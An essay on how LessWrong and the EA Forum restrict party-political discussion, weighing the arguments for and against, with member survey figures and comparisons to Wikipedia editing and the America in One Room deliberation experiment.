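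In November 2024 a member of the EA Forum wrote a short post arguing that one presidential candidate was much better than the other on five subjects: AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people outside the United States. He urged American readers to vote for that candidate. According to *Politics and the EA Forum*, the complaint he published a few hours later, the post had a score of 23 from readers' votes after an hour. It disappeared from the frontpage shortly afterwards, and fewer people read it.

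He thought the election would probably matter more to the movement's causes than any other event that year, and asked why effective altruists, of all people, could not discuss it rationally. The moderators had followed their policy, which specifically covers this kind of post. But the distinction it makes is rather small, since he could have posted a scoring system for the same five subjects to the frontpage, and any reader could then have worked out which candidate came first.

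Several people thought the forum was inconsistent. It had allowed long and bitter frontpage posts about how an organisation called Nonlinear treated its staff, although a presidential election would affect far more people. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed but wanted to hide the Nonlinear posts too. He thought partisan American politics was easy to recognise and clearly hard to discuss rationally. Another member replied that the dispute over Nonlinear had to be visible because it concerned the community itself and called for the community to act.

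Nanda also rejected letting readers' votes decide, because people vote for posts that express their own strong feelings. In his view, the Nonlinear posts had scored very highly but were unproductive. The same objection applies to a suggestion once made on LessWrong that any personal post should appear on the homepage after earning enough votes, since a furious post that most members agree with would easily earn them.

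One member asked for examples of political discussions that had actually harmed the EA Forum. People offered only a few, mainly arguments over controversial speakers at a 2024 conference, and others did not think those were political in the same sense. Another member remembered the forum's political discussions as quite civil but thought the policy might be the reason. Someone suggested relaxing the policy to find out, since moderators could tighten it again. But if LessWrong's 2020 notice is right about who joins and who leaves, the damage would be harder to undo than some bad threads, because the members who left might not return.

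### How advice became avoidance

Both forums are stricter about politics than the essay that LessWrong members usually cite. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer", Yudkowsky advised writers not to use political examples needlessly or take cheap shots at a party. *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* describes how this advice grew into a vague norm on LessWrong against discussing politics at all. Not everyone read the essay, and those who did forgot most of the detail but remembered the title. They repeated it to their friends, some of whom took it to mean that politics was simply bad.

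The post therefore reprinted the whole essay under a title that states the advice. This was a sensible remedy, given its explanation that people remember about as many words as a title contains.

Politeness may have helped the norm spread. A reader suggested that when someone argued badly about politics, it was kinder to reply that "politics is the mind-killer" than to tell him that he himself was not ready to discuss it. Because the polite reply criticised the subject, members who could discuss politics well got the same message as those who could not.

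Members have pointed out for years that people misread the essay, but some of them still defend the norm. One argued that people express party loyalty by default, so a forum that stops discouraging it will soon have plenty. He had watched LessWrong handle other subjects tied to people's identities and did not trust its members to do better with politics. His argument does not depend on what Yudkowsky meant in 2007, and it has to be judged by what happens on forums.

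### The case for discussing politics

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, proposed in 2014 that people call politics "hard mode" instead of "the mind-killer". The term comes from video games, where it means a more difficult version of the same game. It implies that beginners should practise on easier subjects but can eventually move on to politics. Calling politics a "mind-killer" gives nobody a reason to improve at it, and it can sound like an insult to people who already work on a political cause.

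The experiments on party bias support Bensinger's wording better than the original. In Stagnaro and colleagues' test, skill with numbers made people more accurate on political questions but did not remove their bias. This is what we would expect if politics is hard to think about, because skill would have made little difference if politics stopped people from thinking.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that avoiding politics had left rationalists and effective altruists with a blind spot about power. Many of them were trying to work out how one AI system could serve one group of people, and paid less attention to how companies, governments and their AI systems would bargain and compete. Critch accepted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had never told anyone to ignore politics. But Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" opens by saying that people "go funny in the head"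 when they talk about politics, and readers who doubt their own judgement may conclude that they should not even think about it. Critch believed that people who hate being manipulated are especially likely to react this way.

An alignment researcher replied that Critch had mixed up two activities: studying how conflicts work and how everyone might avoid the worst results, and deciding who ought to have power and trying to give it to them. He thought the community did a lot of the first and deliberately did little of the second. He roughly estimated that in 2020, under 2% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, dealt with interactions between several AI systems, compared with 10 to 20% of the community's own work.

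Critch agreed that his community did better than the average AI researcher, but he was comparing it with the people who will shape the future, many of whom are very good at gaining power. Later events mostly support his view. In 2022 effective altruists knew a great deal about pandemics but badly misjudged how Democrats in Oregon would see $14 million of spending, which studying bargaining between hypothetical AI systems had not prepared them to predict.

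Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, objected in 2019 to discussing political questions only in the abstract. The 2020 notice gives an example of this approach. To explain that political factions often divide over facts rather than values, a writer could invent one faction that believes vanilla ice cream causes cancer and another that denies it. Nobody would argue about which invented faction was right, whereas naming two real factions would lead readers to argue almost entirely about that.

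This works well for explaining a pattern that the writer already understands. Dai was concerned with the earlier stage, when people are still looking for the pattern. If they move to general principles too early, they may choose ones that do not fit the real cases, and they cannot check because nobody is allowed to mention a real case. His main example was a long and unpleasant argument on LessWrong in 2009. He believed that members understood much better why people take offence after it, but admitted that it had been a distraction and might have harmed the reputation of AI safety.

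A reader of the 2020 notice disliked invented examples because he thought that if the best examples of an idea were political, readers would think of them even if the writer invented others. He concluded that LessWrong should exclude the idea too. His rule is clear, but taken literally it would exclude most discussion of voting, lobbying and law, including how to get an AI safety bill through Congress.

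### The case for restraint

Evan Hubinger's reply to Dai is probably the best argument for keeping politics off a forum. He wanted somewhere to discuss AI safety without readers associating him with other political opinions, whether or not he held them. Another reader did not mind the debates himself, but he had stopped mentioning LessWrong to people he knew because anyone who wanted to judge him by the site could find too many embarrassing quotations.

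Hubinger suggested that members should talk about politics in person. Dai asked how much AI safety research would slow down if nobody could write about it. Hubinger thought it would slow down a lot, but that politics was different because online political argument is mostly about winning. Talking in person also favours people near San Francisco, where many rationalists live, and leaves no record for others to read or correct. A reader advised Dai to learn about politics by joining a party or a campaign instead. Dai answered that he had joined such groups, but that people there lacked the reasoning skills or the background knowledge, such as game theory, to discuss politics well. He thought he needed both to watch politics in practice and to analyse it with other people.

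The EA Forum has a more practical reason for restraint. As one member put it in 2024, the movement has to work with whoever wins. Nearly all the partisan posts on the forum would favour Democrats, and readers could find the same information elsewhere. A Republican official who looked up the movement would see those posts on its most public website.

LessWrong occasionally gets new users who post only about politics, usually badly, and members vote their posts down until they leave. A few such users are easy to handle, but in the 2026 argument a reader described how a larger number might take over. In his account, one or two Republicans leave, so Democrats feel freer to criticise Republicans, and more Republicans leave. The zealots who replace them write a lot of poor material, which buries good posts and discourages people from writing more of them. He thought this had already happened on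 Bluesky and in many Reddit discussion groups.

This account of how forums decline is plausible, but neither forum has tested it. It also implies that moderators should worry most when one side is already small, as it is on both forums.

### The forums' political make-up

In a survey of effective altruists in 2024, which had 2,078 respondents, 70% described themselves as left-leaning and 4.5% as right-leaning. LessWrong's unofficial survey for the same year offered different labels and got only 279 responses, so its figures are much less reliable:

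| LessWrong, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Liberal | 36% |
| Libertarian | 28% |
| Social democrat | 18% |
| Conservative | 5% |
| Green | 5% |
| Other labels | 9% |

About half of the LessWrong respondents lived in the United States. Neither survey used a random sample, and people who feel out of place in a community may be less likely to answer its survey.

The American figures for effective altruism are even more lopsided, with 77% on the left and 2% on the right, a ratio of about 37 to 1. Youth does not explain this, since Democrats outnumber Republicans by less than 2 to 1 among Americans of Generation Z, although about half belong to neither party. An EA Forum member argued that if the movement had such an imbalance by race or sex, people would suspect discrimination and try to correct it.

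There is weak evidence that people on the right are also more likely to leave. The survey's organisers tried to match people who answered in 2022 with those who answered in 2024. They could not match 85% of centre-right respondents or 83% of those on the right, compared with 77% on the left and 73% on the centre-left. Very few people on the right took part, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the unmatched respondents had probably just skipped a survey or given a different email address.

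A one-sided forum can still correct its own mistakes, but it finds them more slowly when its members like the conclusion. Suppose a post contains an error that favours the left, and a careful reader has a 5% chance of spotting it if they like the conclusion and a 14% chance if they dislike it. This 9-point gap is about the size of the party bias that Stagnaro and colleagues measured.

- If all ten readers like the conclusion, the chance that nobody spots the error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
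- If five like it and five dislike it, the chance is 0.95⁵ × 0.86⁵, or about 36%.

With 100 careful readers who all like the conclusion, the chance that the error survives falls to 0.6%. So a modest bias does little harm to the most popular posts and more to the many that few people read closely. This assumes that people who spot an error say so. On a forum where readers vote on comments, someone who corrects a popular political claim may lose points, and could reasonably decide to stay silent.

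A forum that lacks members of a political group also lacks that group's knowledge. Effective altruists can check one another's arithmetic about an AI bill, but few of them can say from experience what a Republican voter in Utah will think of it.

LessWrong may be better protected against one-sided discussion than its left-right split suggests, because over a quarter of its survey respondents were libertarians, compared with 7% in the effective altruism survey. Libertarians and social democrats disagree about whether governments should regulate companies at all, which is a central question in AI law. If the two groups argue openly, they can correct each other's mistakes even though neither includes many Republicans.

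### When the main subject becomes political

LessWrong members noticed early that AI risk might become a political subject on the forum. In 2012 a reader pointed out that some of the rudest recent exchanges were about whether AI was a serious danger, especially where LessWrong disagreed with mainstream researchers. He worried that estimates of the risk were becoming a sign of group membership, and asked whether AI risk had become a "mind-killer", the forum's term for a subject that, like politics, makes people reason badly.

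One commenter asked whether they should celebrate AI risk becoming political, since that would have to happen if people ever took it seriously and was much better than the risk being ignored. The reader disagreed, because the stakes made errors of reasoning more harmful here than anywhere else. Both were right, since politicians did take up the subject and each side's supporters now have new reasons to misjudge it.

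In the 2012 argument, people took sides over AI rather than along party lines, so a rule against party politics would not have prevented it. When Hubinger proposed keeping politics separate, Zack Davis made the related point that whether a subject is political depends on the time and place. Astronomy was political in Rome in 1632, when the Church was about to try Galileo, but not in Berkeley in 2019. A forum limited to uncontroversial subjects would have had to exclude astronomy at the time when discussing it mattered most.

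LessWrong and the EA Forum could ban party politics without losing much only while the parties ignored AI, which they no longer do. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 53% of respondents considered themselves at least partly members of the AI alignment community, and some complained that the site had too much about AI. Nobody seems to have published a careful count of how many posts concern AI policy, but almost any post about an actual AI bill now has to mention Trump, the Democratic committee chairs or the companies that fund candidates.

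The EA Forum currently promotes posts about AI laws but not posts about which candidates would pass them, although whether a law passes depends largely on who wins elections. LessWrong favours posts that will still be useful in ten years, which disadvantages posts about a bill that may need attention next week. Both sites therefore give the most prominence to the least urgent part of the subject. Members can find the rest on personal blogs, but many don't know where to look. One reader was surprised to learn that there was a button for personal posts when a moderator suggested making it easier to see.

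The rule also cannot stop people from moving their coordination to private documents and messages, as happened in the fundraising that Raymond Arnold described. Some privacy was necessary, but a forum that discourages open discussion of candidates makes it more likely that donors will hear only from the people raising the money.

### What happened when others mixed the parties

Wikipedia lets people with opposing politics edit the same page. Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied the results in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), analysing millions of edits across more than 200,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much he or she contributed to articles on liberal and on conservative subjects, and surveyed some editors to check that these estimates matched the views people reported.

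Wikipedia articles edited by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than articles by editors who mostly agreed, and they tended to be better than articles by moderates. The pattern was strongest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and even science. On the pages where editors discuss changes, the mixed groups argued at greater length, stayed closer to the content, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules.

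The study was observational, so mixed editing may not have caused all of the improvement. For example, important subjects attract good editors as well as people from both sides. Also, someone who edits many articles about conservatism might be a liberal who wants to correct them. Still, the result suggests that partisans don't always make a discussion worse.

Wikipedia's example doesn't show that LessWrong should put elections on its frontpage. Wikipedia's editors must agree on one text, cite published sources and write neutrally, and others eventually undo the work of anyone who refuses. Forum members write separate posts and can ignore their critics. Wikipedia also had many liberals and many conservatives. If a forum with 70% of its members on one side and under 5% on the other promoted political posts, it would get more political argument without the balance that seems to have made such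 argument useful on Wikipedia.

America in One Room, an experiment led by James Fishkin and Larry Diamond of Stanford University, deliberately balanced its political discussions. In September 2019 it brought just over 500 registered voters, chosen to represent the country, to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about a dozen, each with a trained moderator. Everyone got the same briefing, which experts from both parties had reviewed, and could question experts with competing views. About 840 similar people who stayed at home answered the same survey questions as the participants.

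Many participants moved away from the most partisan positions. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Each party's supporters also felt warmer towards the other party, by roughly 13 points on a 0–100 scale. The comparison group changed much less.

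These changes are much larger than those Kim and colleagues got from a short conversation with a chatbot. However, the organisers measured people's opinions, which can converge without becoming more accurate. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may also be unusually open-minded. Participants got the briefing, moderators, experts and mixed groups all at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

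In both cases people had a shared task, firm rules and real opponents. LessWrong and the EA Forum have the rules and many of the right habits, but few opponents. Hiding political posts will not bring in more, and promoting them might drive out the few who remain. The moderators could instead try a small version of the Dallas design. They could invite a Republican and a Democrat who know an AI bill well to argue about it, have both check a factual summary beforehand, and moderate the comments strictly. LessWrong's core team has only four people, so doing this for every political post would be too much work, but they could probably manage it for the few bills with a real chance of becoming law.
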